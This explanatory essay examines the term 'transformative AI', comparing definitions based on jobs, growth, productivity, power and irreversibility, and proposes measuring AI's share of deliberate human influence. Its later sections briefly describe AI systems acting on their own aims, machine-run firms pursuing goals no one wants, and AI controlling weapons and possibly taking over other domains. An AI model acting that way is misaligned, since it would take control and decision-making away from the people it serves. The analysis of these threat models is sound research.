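# Transformative AI: the share of human influence that runs through AI, compared with the agricultural and industrial revolutions

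## What the term means and why it was introduced

Transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term classifies a system by its effect on the world, regardless of whether it thinks the way people do or has feelings. A program that beats every human at chess is not transformative, because its wins change little outside chess. If a system completely changed how farms, factories, laboratories and ministries work, it would be transformative even if it had no resemblance to a human mind.

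This sense of the term goes back to Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). At the time, Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving. Economists have since adopted the term. The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, has a volume by Ajay Agrawal, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek titled *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026).

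Human-level AI, the more familiar idea, is a machine that can carry out the same range of intellectual tasks as a person. Our World in Data's 2022 essay *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world* compares this idea with transformative AI and gives a reason to look at effects instead: comparing machines with people is misleading, because machines far surpass people in some ways and fall short in others. Computers store and process far more information than any person can. Image generators in 2022 could paint anything in any style within seconds, but they could also give a horse five legs. With a definition based on effects, nobody has to decide whether such a machine is above or below human level. However, transformative AI is hard to picture because its definition doesn't list any abilities.

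### A funder's question

Karnofsky's companion essay to the first, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explains that Open Philanthropy judged possible fields for its grants by their importance (how many people a problem affects, and how deeply), how much others neglected them, and whether useful work was possible. Because the organisation was willing to fund long shots if the potential benefit was large enough, its staff also asked what the most extreme outcome in each field might be, even if it was unlikely. In American policy, they had discussed changes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Karnofsky thought some fields needed a larger standard of comparison, so he proposed asking whether anything in them could compare with the most important developments in history. He thought that most of the issues Open Philanthropy worked on would not meet this standard,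 but that AI might.

Karnofsky had in mind the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which he believed had made "fundamental, permanent changes in the nature of civilization". He saw two main ways AI could match them. AI systems might outperform people in such a wide array of jobs that they remake the economy directly. Or they might contribute so much to science and engineering that some other transformative technology arrives far sooner than anyone expected. He also observed that both revolutions seem to have come largely from new technologies and ideas, which people developed by applying their intelligence. That is some reason to take machines seriously if they can do the same.

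Karnofsky partly agreed with sceptics that any forecast of a third transition on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions deserves a heavy discount. But he pointed out that the first two had happened in the last 10,000 years or so, the second within the last 300, and that each had sped up innovation and growth, which arguably made another more likely. Two cases are too few to establish a frequency, and neither is evidence about AI in particular, but they do show that such transitions can happen. Karnofsky didn't need much more than that from history, since he was defending a probability of at least 10% over twenty years and based that figure mainly on conversations with AI researchers.

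He also considered other candidates, including very cheap clean energy, atomically precise manufacturing and a far better ability to modify the human body. He did not think most of them were much more likely than transformative AI over the same twenty years, with pandemics the main exception. He also thought that unexpectedly fast progress in AI could speed up almost any of them.

The term also helped the funder separate the most important developments in AI from the rest. In the companion essay, Karnofsky expected self-driving cars, cheaper surveillance and the automation of many jobs to matter whether or not they counted as transformative, but he thought most of the field's importance lay in developments that did count. This purpose explains much of the term's imprecision. A funder choosing between AI and, say, immigration policy needs to know whether the stakes differ by orders of magnitude,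 and a comparison with the Industrial Revolution is exact enough for that. It is much less useful to someone who wants to know whether the transition has begun. Karnofsky added a second definition, with more detailed conditions about research, jobs and AI-based technologies such as autonomous weapons, but he called it "far from precise" too.

### The two revolutions

The agricultural revolution, also called the Neolithic revolution, was the change from hunting and gathering wild plants to growing crops and breeding animals. It began about 12,000 years ago in the Near East (Karnofsky and Our World in Data both use the rounder figure of 10,000). People in several other parts of the world later took up farming independently. Farming let the same land feed many more people, and most farmers came to live in permanent villages.

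The Industrial Revolution was the change from making things by hand to making them with machines. It began in Britain in the eighteenth century. Cotton spinning was among the first trades to mechanise, and steam engines that burned coal gradually took over work that muscle, wind and running water had done. Western Europe and North America followed in the nineteenth century. Output per person, which had grown very slowly or not at all for most of history, began a lasting rise.

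*Closer to Language than Steam* (2025), a paper on AI and productivity, notes that the agricultural and industrial revolutions were each confined at first to certain regions and to one sector, farming and manufacturing respectively. A visitor to Lancashire in 1780 could have seen the new spinning machines without any way of knowing that they were part of a change that would affect the whole world. When a technology is defined by its eventual effects, people may not be able to tell early on whether it meets the definition.

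Many readers underestimate the scale of change that the comparison implies. In a 2019 note, *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Luke Muehlhauser reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. He attributed this partly to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means a far smaller change. The second and third revolutions in that count are usually the ones that electricity and then computers brought. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the first Industrial Revolution was far larger than the effects of the two later revolutions, the Black Death or the two world wars.

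Muehlhauser conceded in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017) that most people use "transformative" for much smaller changes, and he hoped somebody would suggest a better term. None has caught on. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor call electricity and the internet transformative but still count them as normal technologies, and they expect AI to be normal in the same sense. They can therefore use the same word as Karnofsky while disagreeing with him about the size of the change.

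The comparison does not imply that the change will be good. Karnofsky expected AI progress to be positive on the whole, but he made the field a priority because of the harm that misuse or a major accident could cause. A decade later, economists and AI experts used the Industrial Revolution as a warning in an open letter, "We Must Act Now", which had close to two hundred signatures on the morning it was published in July. Wright (2026) describes the letter in *Economists Are Comparing the AI Boom to the Industrial Revolution* and summarises the lesson by saying that factories and locomotives brought material wealth, along with mechanised warfare and an atmosphere full of carbon.

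### General-purpose technology, AGI and superintelligence

A related term is general-purpose technology, which means a technology that keeps improving, spreads across the economy and makes many other inventions possible. The steam engine, electricity and the computer are the usual examples, and *AI and the Economy* (2026) finds all three traits in AI already. According to *The Agentic Economy* (2026), the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described such technologies in 1995 as engines of growth whose impact depends on further innovation in the sectors that adopt them. Our World in Data traces the agricultural and industrial revolutions to two such technologies, farming and machine manufacturing. But a general-purpose technology isn't necessarily transformative. On Muehlhauser's charts, the revolutions named after electricity and the computer fall well short of the first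 industrial revolution. Calling AI a general-purpose technology is therefore a much weaker claim than calling it transformative.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can match people across roughly the whole range of intellectual tasks. Writers define that level differently. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, cites a 1997 definition from work on international security, under which AGI must be usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and tests for ten separate mental abilities.

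These differences determine whether a system counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, a score of 57% and found that its greatest weakness was long-term memory. A few months later, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that existing language models were already AGI. Erika Johnson, who wrote up their argument for the University of California, explains that they require only the flexible competence of an individual human, and that no single human masters everything.

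The dispute over AGI intensified in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether the model met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The AI researcher Toby Walsh was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do (Information Age, *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term".

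Superintelligence is a higher bar. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book of that name Karnofsky quotes, defines it as an intellect far better than humans in virtually every domain of interest. People still speak of it as something to come, though some expect it soon. The experts in Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, think it may arrive as early as 2027.

Karnofsky wanted a term less restrictive than "AGI" or "superintelligence". One of his examples is an AI system that can read the scientific literature, form new hypotheses and design experiments to test them, well enough to speed up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but is very bad at running a business, teaching a class or settling a dispute. It would not be AGI, because it could not do most intellectual work, and for the same reason it would certainly not be a superintelligence. But it would be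 transformative, because within a few decades people would have medicines, materials and machines that would otherwise have taken centuries to develop. Karnofsky included such systems for two reasons. Their risks and benefits might differ from those of a superintelligence and still deserve a funder's attention. They also add to the ways a transition could happen, many of which do not require reproducing all the functions of a human brain.

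AGI could also exist without being transformative. Karnofsky thought that AGI would probably, though not certainly, be transformative. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), an economics paper, cites evidence that current models already count as AGI but notes that the transformation has not yet occurred. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, distinguishes three stages: a capability first exists, it is used in widespread products and workflows, and productivity, labour markets or national security measurably change. AGI can arrive before the transformation because it belongs to the first stage and transformative AI to the last. Law, regulation or a company's own strategy can hold a capable system back at the first stage for some time.

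### From effects to a share of influence

A year after Karnofsky's essay, his colleague Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk, put the idea in a form that is easier to reason about. In the talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), Dewey showed a chart of energy use through the Industrial Revolution, in which traditional biofuels shrink to a very small percentage of the total as new energy sources are added. Most of what people did came to depend on those new sources. Dewey suggested that AI would have a transformative impact in a similar way, by becoming "a really large percentage of how humanity influences the world". Influence here means the power to affect what happens in the world, whether by work, decisions, force or persuasion.

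Thinking in terms of a share has an advantage over only comparing AI with past revolutions, because a share could, in principle, be estimated in any year, whereas historians can tell how large a revolution was only after it has run much of its course. It also makes clear that people's share can fall even if they do as much as before. For example, a village that burns as much wood as ever will account for a smaller share of the fuel burned if the coal-fired town beside it grows a hundredfold.

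Unlike energy, influence has no unit of measurement, and Dewey didn't say what percentage would be large enough. AI systems also make choices as they work, unlike coal, which is why he added that they would "hopefully" be acting on our behalf.

The RAND report illustrates how hard it is to measure AI's share of human influence. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of its prose. The lead researcher supplied the outlines and direction, and the human team checked the facts, removed references the models had invented and made the substantive decisions. AI's share of the report is therefore large if we count words, but very small if we count decisions about what to argue. The same difficulty arises in asking how much of what humanity does to the world passes through AI, and how much would have to before the share is large in the sense that Karnofsky and Dewey had in mind.

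## Definitions that measure AI by its effects

People who use the term "transformative AI" agree that it refers to AI's effects, but some look at jobs and wages, while others look at economic growth, power, or whether anyone could undo the change. Their thresholds differ so much that one system could easily qualify under one definition and fall far short under another.

### Karnofsky's two definitions

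Karnofsky gave two definitions in 2016. The first is the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which he called rough. The second consists of three tests, and AI that passes any one of them counts as transformative:

- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, without human help, to develop some other technology that people eventually credit as the main cause of a transition on the scale of the two revolutions.
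- AI systems could do, unaided and for roughly what it would cost to employ people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned more than half of its wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built on AI becomes so advanced that it is itself the main cause of such a transition.

The second test, about work, is the most concrete. It covers what AI could do, whether or not employers have adopted it. Cost matters, so a robot that picks strawberries for ten times a picker's wage would fail the test. The result can also depend on whether jobs or wages are counted. A corporate lawyer in New York holds one job but earns as much as dozens of farm labourers in a poor country, so AI that could do the office work of rich countries might be able to do the work that earns half of the world's wages long before it could do half of the world's jobs.

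Karnofsky tied this test to the jobs of 2016. The investor Vinod Khosla has proposed a similar definition without a date, which is AI that can do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. Agrawal and colleagues described a problem with such percentages in a 2024 draft on the economics of transformative AI. The tasks that people do change as machines take some of them over, and machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of the tasks that people did in 1800. Because people move on to other work, a percentage measured against current tasks could stay low while machines do more and more. A fixed list of jobs avoids this problem but becomes a poorer guide to what matters as it ages. Anyone who wants to measure AI's share of human influence also has to choose between a fixed baseline and one that changes.

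The first test, about science, requires AI to work "unaided". Karnofsky thought that people and AI might make faster progress together, and he didn't expect laboratories to stop employing scientists. He included the condition to distinguish clearly between systems that could pass the test and the AI of 2016. An AI system that made chemists fifty times as productive would fail the test if it couldn't make discoveries without them, but it would still satisfy the rough definition if their discoveries set off a new industrial revolution. Conversely, AI that could do half of the world's jobs would pass the work test, even if governments kept it out of workplaces and it caused no transition.

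Karnofsky accepted that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought AI that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. He also wanted the detailed definition to help people judge in the future whether transformative AI had been developed. Only the work test is much use for that, because the other two depend on what people will later see as the main cause of a transition, which nobody can know during the transition.

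Some economists have since made the work test much stricter. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines transformative AI as AI that enables unaided machines to "perform every economically valuable task better than humans", so that using it would fully automate human labour. The paper quotes Karnofsky's comparison with the two revolutions as if it meant the same thing, and sets the bar somewhat above AGI, although Karnofsky chose the term because he wanted a lower bar than AGI. The stricter sense is still in use. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (September 2026) models one scenario in which AI fully automates some essential tasks and another in which it automates all of them, and uses the term only for the second. Two economists who both cite Karnofsky could therefore disagree about whether AI that does 95% of all paid work is transformative.

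### Welfare, wealth or power

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, chose a broader definition. His *AI Governance* (2018) defines transformative AI as "advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". A footnote places this between the everyday reorganisation of industries and effects as large as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, which he called revolutionary. He wanted a middle definition so that researchers on AI governance could take part in the wider discussion of AI's effects, though he saw a risk that they would lose sight of the largest ones. He also hoped it would keep them alert to small beginnings, since most people would have seen nothing revolutionary in the first domesticated plants or the first steam engines.

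Dafoe gave no threshold for "radical", so his definition can't settle borderline cases. Its main contribution is the word "power", which brings it closer than the others to Dewey's idea of influence. His examples include new tools of state repression and changes in how secure a country's nuclear deterrent is. Either could alter who decides what happens in the world without increasing economic output.

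### Thresholds for growth and productivity

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI by economic growth instead of historical comparison, as software that causes "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy", assuming it is "used everywhere that it would be economically profitable to use it". *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, Matthijs Maas's 2023 review of 101 definitions of terms for advanced AI, includes her wording. If the world economy normally grows by about 3% a year, the threshold is about 30%, and the economy would double in under three years instead of twenty-three.

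Because the definition assumes that the software is used wherever it is profitable, slow adoption or a legal ban doesn't disqualify it, as long as full use would have produced that much growth. The research group Epoch's definition similarly covers AI that would bring about a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution if it were widely deployed. The drawback is that no statistic can confirm that a system qualifies. Someone has to estimate how fast the economy would grow if everyone who could profit from the software used it, and the estimate depends on what wages, energy prices and laws would be in that case.

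*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets a lower threshold for a different quantity. It defines transformative AI as AI that increases the growth of total factor productivity "by at least 3 to 5 times the historical averages", according to a summary by the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025). RAND describes total factor productivity as the part of growth in output per hour worked that remains after accounting for improvements in the quality of labour and increases in the capital available to each worker. Economists usually attribute this remainder to better technology and better ways of organising work. If total factor productivity had been growing by 1% a year, AI would have to raise that rate to at least 3% to 5%.

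A booming economy could meet one threshold but not the other. Suppose AI leads companies to build so many robots and power stations that world output grows by 30% a year, mainly because of the extra machines. That would meet Cotra's threshold, but growth in total factor productivity might rise much less, because it excludes the extra machines' contribution. Conversely, productivity growth of 4% a year would be extraordinary by historical standards but fall well short of a tenfold acceleration. "At least 3 to 5 times" is also an odd minimum, since it leaves unclear whether a fourfold increase is enough.

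Brynjolfsson and his co-authors name three ways AI might produce such growth. It might make radically new goods, services or production processes possible. It might change which inputs are scarce, above all by making cognitive labour abundant. Or it might lead to new kinds of economic organisations and institutions.

Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek haven't always defined transformative AI with a number. In their 2024 draft, they adopted Karnofsky's definition and added that the transition would happen much faster than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. They proposed tracking many indicators together, including AI's energy use, wages, interest rates and labour's share of income, and did not expect a sharp boundary at any single point in any of them. In September 2025, the month their agenda appeared as a working paper, they held a conference where they described transformative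 AI by its abilities. According to their *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, they asked participants to imagine what Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of AI systems that match or surpass the brightest people in nearly every cognitive field and work 10 to 100 times faster.

Such a "country" could exist for years before productivity growth tripled and met the agenda's threshold. At the same conference, the economist Ben Jones argued that experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the speed of innovation even if intelligence were unlimited.

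People also disagree about whether the definition should include speed. The three economists helped organise the July 2026 open letter "We Must Act Now", which warned of a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame" (Forbes, 2026). Karnofsky's rough definition has no time limit, so a change as large as the Industrial Revolution would satisfy it even if it took 200 years. The same change might not satisfy Cotra's definition, because the economy might never grow fast enough in any one decade.

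Some definitions of AGI also use economic thresholds. METR's *AGI*, a short guide to the term, mentions thresholds of 10% annual growth in world GDP and $100 billion in profits. Profit is a particularly weak measure of how much the world has changed, because a company can earn it by taking customers from its rivals.

### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) were dissatisfied with vague wording, so in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* they turned to the literature on how earlier technologies had changed societies. They concluded that transformative changes share one feature, which they call practical irreversibility. A change is practically irreversible if no group, however motivated, could reverse it with the knowledge and resources available to that group.

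A technology can become irreversible because people depend on it. Getting rid of electricity today would very likely kill many people, since healthcare and international trade rely on it. A technology can also become irreversible by permanently changing incentives, as nuclear weapons did for conflicts between great powers. But minor changes can be irreversible too. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, which people have never managed to replace although it is now commonly thought to be a poor arrangement of keys. They therefore also consider a change's breadth, which is how many parts of life it affects, and its extremity, which is how large it is for its time.

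This gives them three levels. Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change one domain, such as warfare or education, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. What they call simply transformative AI could do the same for most important aspects of life, and one sign would be a rise in productivity throughout the economy. Their historical examples are electricity and the internal combustion engine. Radically transformative AI could also drastically change the measures people use for human progress and well-being, or reverse social trends that had seemed irreversible. Only this level is equivalent to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

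What Karnofsky calls transformative, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call radically transformative. In his Open Philanthropy note, Muehlhauser complained that readers wrongly picture a "fourth industrial revolution", which is close to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also collected even looser uses of the term from 2018, including a Deloitte report on how AI was transforming finance and a White House statement that it was quickly transforming American life and business. A forecast of "transformative AI by 2035" could therefore mean a change on the scale of electricity or a far larger one on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

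Nuclear weapons are difficult to place on this scale because it treats breadth and extremity as rising together. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe the weapons' effect as extreme but narrow, and put them on the lowest level. They say in a note that they did this for pragmatic reasons. Dafoe, by contrast, named the "nuclear revolution" alongside the industrial one as a comparison for what AI might do.

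Dafoe's choice seems better for studying influence. Nuclear weapons do almost none of the world's work, and no country has used one in war since 1945, but they have affected what the great powers dare to do to one another ever since. AI with a comparable role in war or politics could have a great deal of influence that would hardly appear in wage or productivity statistics. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also put AI surveillance and autonomous weapons on the lowest level, but they concede that these might rank higher if surveillance led to lasting authoritarian rule, or if the weapons led to an unprecedented war between great powers.

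The levels don't have to come in order, either. Steam power had limited uses at first and later led to the Industrial Revolution, whereas nuclear weapons did not directly lead to any broader transformation. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also think that radically transformative AI could arrive without smaller transformations to serve as warnings. If so, governments can't safely wait until AI has transformed one sector to prepare for a radical transformation.

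### Three dates

An AI system could be said to become transformative at any of at least three points: when the capability exists, when the outcome is settled, or when the effects have arrived. The research group Convergence Analysis separates the first from the last and adds a stage between them in which people put the system to use. The idea of a settled outcome comes from a footnote by Muehlhauser. He saw a decent chance that developments in the next few decades would more or less lock in AI's full impact, though he did not necessarily expect the impact itself in that time. He suggested that the effects of the Industrial Revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, although most of them had not yet happened.

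In 1810 no public railway anywhere used steam locomotives, and someone measuring the effects of the Industrial Revolution would have found little outside a few British industries. Muehlhauser suggests that it may already have been too late to prevent the rest. The "may" is important because his claim depends on what would have happened if people had acted differently. Historians can argue about whether a different war or a different government could still have stopped industrialisation, but they can't test the answer. The irreversibility in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition is easier to examine because it concerns changes that have already taken place, while Muehlhauser was writing about effects that were still to come.

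Even the first date can be hard to recognise. Dafoe gives the example of penicillin, which Alexander Fleming discovered about ten years before anyone convincingly demonstrated its value and a major funder took it seriously.

The definitions refer to different dates. Cotra's and Dafoe's definitions, Karnofsky's work test and the full-automation definition refer to the first date, because they depend on what AI could do. The productivity threshold refers to the last date, because the growth has to happen. So does the definition that Convergence Analysis itself proposes, AI that "causes significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". Karnofsky's rough definition, AI that "precipitates" a transition, fits the middle date best, because precipitating a transition means starting it, even if most of it is still to come.

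A government that hopes to change the outcome has to act by the middle date, which nobody knows how to measure. Agrawal and his co-authors warned in a 2024 draft that it might be too late to act if economists waited until the technology was fully developed. Convergence Analysis expects that society could be transformed soon after transformative AI is developed, partly because people now adopt new technologies faster than they used to. If the AI consists of powerful autonomous agents, adoption may hardly matter, and the pace would depend on the agents' goals and abilities.

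### One system under every definition

Suppose a company builds an AI system for research in chemistry and medicine. It reads the literature, forms hypotheses and runs automated laboratories without human help, but it can't do any other job. For ten years, regulators restrict it to a handful of laboratories. By year 15, companies in a dozen countries have copies, and no government could get rid of them all. By year 40, its medicines have added thirty years to the average healthy life, and its new materials have made clean energy extremely cheap. Growth in total factor productivity has risen from 1% to 4% a year, and world economic growth from 3% to 7%. Even if everyone who could profit from the system had used it from the start, the economy would not have grown faster than 7% a year.

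| Definition | Is the system transformative? | When could people tell? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison with the two revolutions | Probably | Around year 40 |
| Science test | Yes, if people credit its inventions with the transition | Around year 40 |
| Work test | No, the work it can do makes up few of the world's jobs and little of its wages | At the start |
| AI-based technology | No, medicines and materials are not themselves AI | Once its products are known |
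| Full automation | No | At the start |
| Radical change in welfare, wealth or power | Yes | At the start, if people foresee what it could do |
| Tenfold faster world growth | No, growth only a little more than doubles | At the start, but only by estimate |
| Productivity growth at three to five times the average | Unclear, it reaches four times | After several years of data |
| Three levels | Radically transformative, if the change is broad enough | At the start, if people foresee what it could do |

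The condition in the last row is open to dispute. Longer lives would affect pensions, careers and families, and cheap energy would affect nearly every industry, so most people would probably call the change broad. But if the system had produced only the medicines, someone could argue that it had profoundly changed only one domain. It would then be on the same level as nuclear weapons, even though it had added more to healthy life than most advances in history.

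The system fails the work test because the people who do that kind of work hold few of the world's jobs and earn only a small part of its wages. The test measures what people are paid for the work, which can be far less than their discoveries are worth to everyone else. The system misses the tenfold threshold because an economy grows by producing more goods and services, and thirty extra years of health add much less to output than they are worth to people.

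Suppose governments had banned the system in its first year and enforced the ban ever since. It would still be transformative under Dafoe's definition, because it could have led to radical changes. Its place among Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's levels would also stay the same, because those levels depend on potential. Under Karnofsky's rough definition, it would never have been transformative, because no transition took place. AI would have gained almost no influence over the world through this system.

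## What a share of influence is and how to compute it

Dewey's idea that AI might become a large percentage of humanity's influence requires a definition of the total. *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014), an earlier essay by Paul Christiano, suggests a possible one. Christiano, an AI researcher who helped pioneer training AI on human feedback, predicted that machine intelligence would speed up economic growth and push down human wages. He also thought human values might stop being the only ones that shape the future, an impact he considered more speculative but more important in the long run.

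People shape the future by wanting particular outcomes and acting to bring them about. Many other processes affect what the world will look like in 50 years without aiming at anything. An asteroid might hit the Earth, the continents will move a little, and landfills will hold more bottles as people throw them away. Christiano thought that very few forces besides people push the world towards goals, and that deliberate action had become more important as people became more capable. Automated decision-making could become another major force of this kind. Machines might make decisions in people's interests, but they might also steer society towards things that people find worthless.

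Christiano thought it would be surprising, though not unthinkable, if, for example, PepsiCo came to control 30% of resources and used them for a corporate mission that no human cared about. PepsiCo can't do this today because it consists of people working together, with a legal duty to serve other people's interests. If machines did all the managing, investing and designing, a company might keep pursuing profit even after people no longer wanted what the profit paid for.

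Dewey's and Christiano's work can be read as suggesting that AI is transformative when more than half of all deliberate influence over the world runs through AI systems. Neither of them proposed this definition or gave a percentage at which AI would become transformative, and no published definition appears to combine a share of influence with a threshold.

### What counts as influence

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability "to secure outcomes it favours", even when others resist. They adapted this definition from the sociologist Max Weber. The power can be economic, political, military or epistemic, which means control over what people know and believe. This definition is broad enough to suit influence too, since an army that takes a city and a newspaper that persuades the city to surrender both affect who governs it.

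Bales (2024) points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that one party can have power over another without using it. Suppose an AI system runs a country's missile defences and never has to fire. It may still have changed what every neighbouring government is willing to risk. That counts as influence because those governments are responding to what the system could do. An ability that nobody knows about and that hasn't yet affected anything is only potential influence, and counting it would make the share a forecast rather than a measure of present influence.

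### What the total includes

Total influence could include everything that shapes the world, or only what someone does on purpose. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas take the broader view in their 2024 essay *On the emergence of history's reins*. They propose judging a force's importance by how much of our explanation of events would be about it. A good explanation of events ten billion years ago would be about physics. For events ten million years ago it would be about evolution, and for events ten thousand years ago it would be partly about culture and the spread of ideas.

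By this standard, deliberate choice has less influence than Christiano's essay might suggest. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think the world is still mostly shaped by forces nobody chose, such as market competition and arms races. For example, many people like to eat meat, and markets have turned their separate preferences into factory farms that many of the same people may find repugnant. Christiano could still be right that humans are almost the only force with goals, because people can have goals without achieving them.

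AI's share of influence is better defined as a share of deliberate influence only. Otherwise, it would depend on how much of history we attribute to markets and luck, which historians will never settle. The drawback is that a large share can sound more impressive than it is. If deliberate action accounted for 30% of what shapes the world and AI carried 60% of that action, AI would account for only 18% of everything. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas consider it conceivable that competition among highly optimised AI systems could leave everyone less able to steer events. AI's share of deliberate influence could then rise while deliberate influence shaped less of the world.

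The total also has to include the influence of AI systems that act on their own aims, although Dewey spoke only of humanity's influence. If such systems exercised 70 of every 100 units of deliberate influence, and people exercised the other 30 without using AI, counting only influence that serves human aims would put AI's share at zero instead of 70 percent.

### Delegated and autonomous influence

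People exercise delegated influence through an AI system when it pursues aims they gave it, and the system's influence is autonomous when no person chose its aims. If AI managed 30% of the world's resources exactly as a company's shareholders wished, all of that influence would be delegated. In Christiano's PepsiCo example, with machines in charge, the influence would be autonomous. AI's share is the same in both cases, so the share alone doesn't show whether people are getting what they want.

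Christiano gave a useful definition of control in another 2014 essay, on machine intelligence and capital. He wrote that values "control" resources when those resources are applied in their service, no matter who nominally owns them. The same essay explains why ownership is a poor measure of influence in today's economy. Someone with 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of world output as income, because most output goes to workers as wages. Christiano expected this gap to close if machines did the work, since whoever owned 1% of the resources would then also own about 1% of the workforce.

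Delegated influence isn't necessarily good for most people. Stead and Hobbs worry that AI could give a head of state or a company's leaders enough power to disempower the majority. A dictator with a perfectly obedient AI army would have a lot of delegated influence, and none of it would be autonomous. So we also need to ask who is delegating.

Many cases fall between the two kinds. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas describe blended agents, such as a government that uses AI for planning and people for some of the judgements. The people might set the goals at first and then gradually revise them on the AI's advice. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) traced who introduced or shaped each requirement in 638 real conversations between people and AI models. The models made 11–26% of the contributions that shaped the goals, but a substantially larger share of those that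 shaped the concrete, lower-level requirements. In a separate user study, participants who saw such an analysis of their own work changed their estimates of who had contributed what by nearly two points on a five-point scale, which suggests that people can be quite wrong about how much they have delegated.

### Adding up the domains

AI can be important in laboratories and almost absent from parliaments, so its overall share has to combine several domains:

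S = sum over domains of (weight of the domain × AI's share in it)

S is AI's share of influence. Each weight is the domain's part of total influence, and the weights add up to 1. The table applies the formula to work, research, armed force, government and culture, where culture means what people read, watch and come to believe. All the figures are invented.

| Domain | AI's share in it | Equal weights | Weights that favour research | Weights that favour the state |
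| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work | 20% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Research | 60% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Armed force | 10% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Government | 5% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Culture | 40% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **AI's overall share** | | **27%** | **39.5%** | **18.5%** |

The AI systems are the same in all three calculations, but the highest result is more than twice the lowest. Each set of weights can be defended. Someone interested in the next century might give more weight to research, because inventions eventually change how people work, fight and govern. Someone worried about the next five years might give more weight to the state, because a government can close a laboratory long before the laboratory's work changes how the country is governed.

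Spending is not a neutral basis for the weights, because it can understate how much influence an activity has. Countries spend only a few per cent of world output on their armed forces, yet armed forces can decide who owns everything else. Spending also falls when a task becomes cheap. If AI wrote all of the world's software at a hundredth of today's cost, software would make up a much smaller part of spending, and AI's overall share might fall because it had made software so cheap.

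Adding the domains together can also hide a danger. If AI controlled every weapon and did nothing else, weighting the five domains equally would give it a share of only 20%, even though it may then be able to take over the other four. The separate figures are therefore at least as informative as the sum.

### How human influence can grow while its share falls

People can do as much as before, or more, even when AI's share of influence is large. Suppose people have 100 units of influence before AI exists. Later the total is 400, with people exercising 150 directly and the other 250 running through AI. AI's share is now 62.5%, but people can do 50% more on their own than before. If the AI's part is entirely delegated, all 400 units are directed toward human aims.

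Bales explains when this is possible by distinguishing two kinds of power. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and one party can gain it without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich while making many other people healthier and more capable. Power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. Bales calls illegitimate power-over domination, and the dominated party loses by definition.

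Human influence can grow alongside AI's in medicine or manufacturing, but in a contest one side's share grows only at the other's expense. If AI systems held 60% of the votes in an election, people would hold 40% no matter how many new medicines they had. Gaining power-to can also hurt others indirectly. Bales gives the example of resources, since a system that buys up scarce land leaves less for everyone else. People might even be numerous and prosperous and still have permanently lost their say over where civilisation is going, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats as a catastrophe in its own right.

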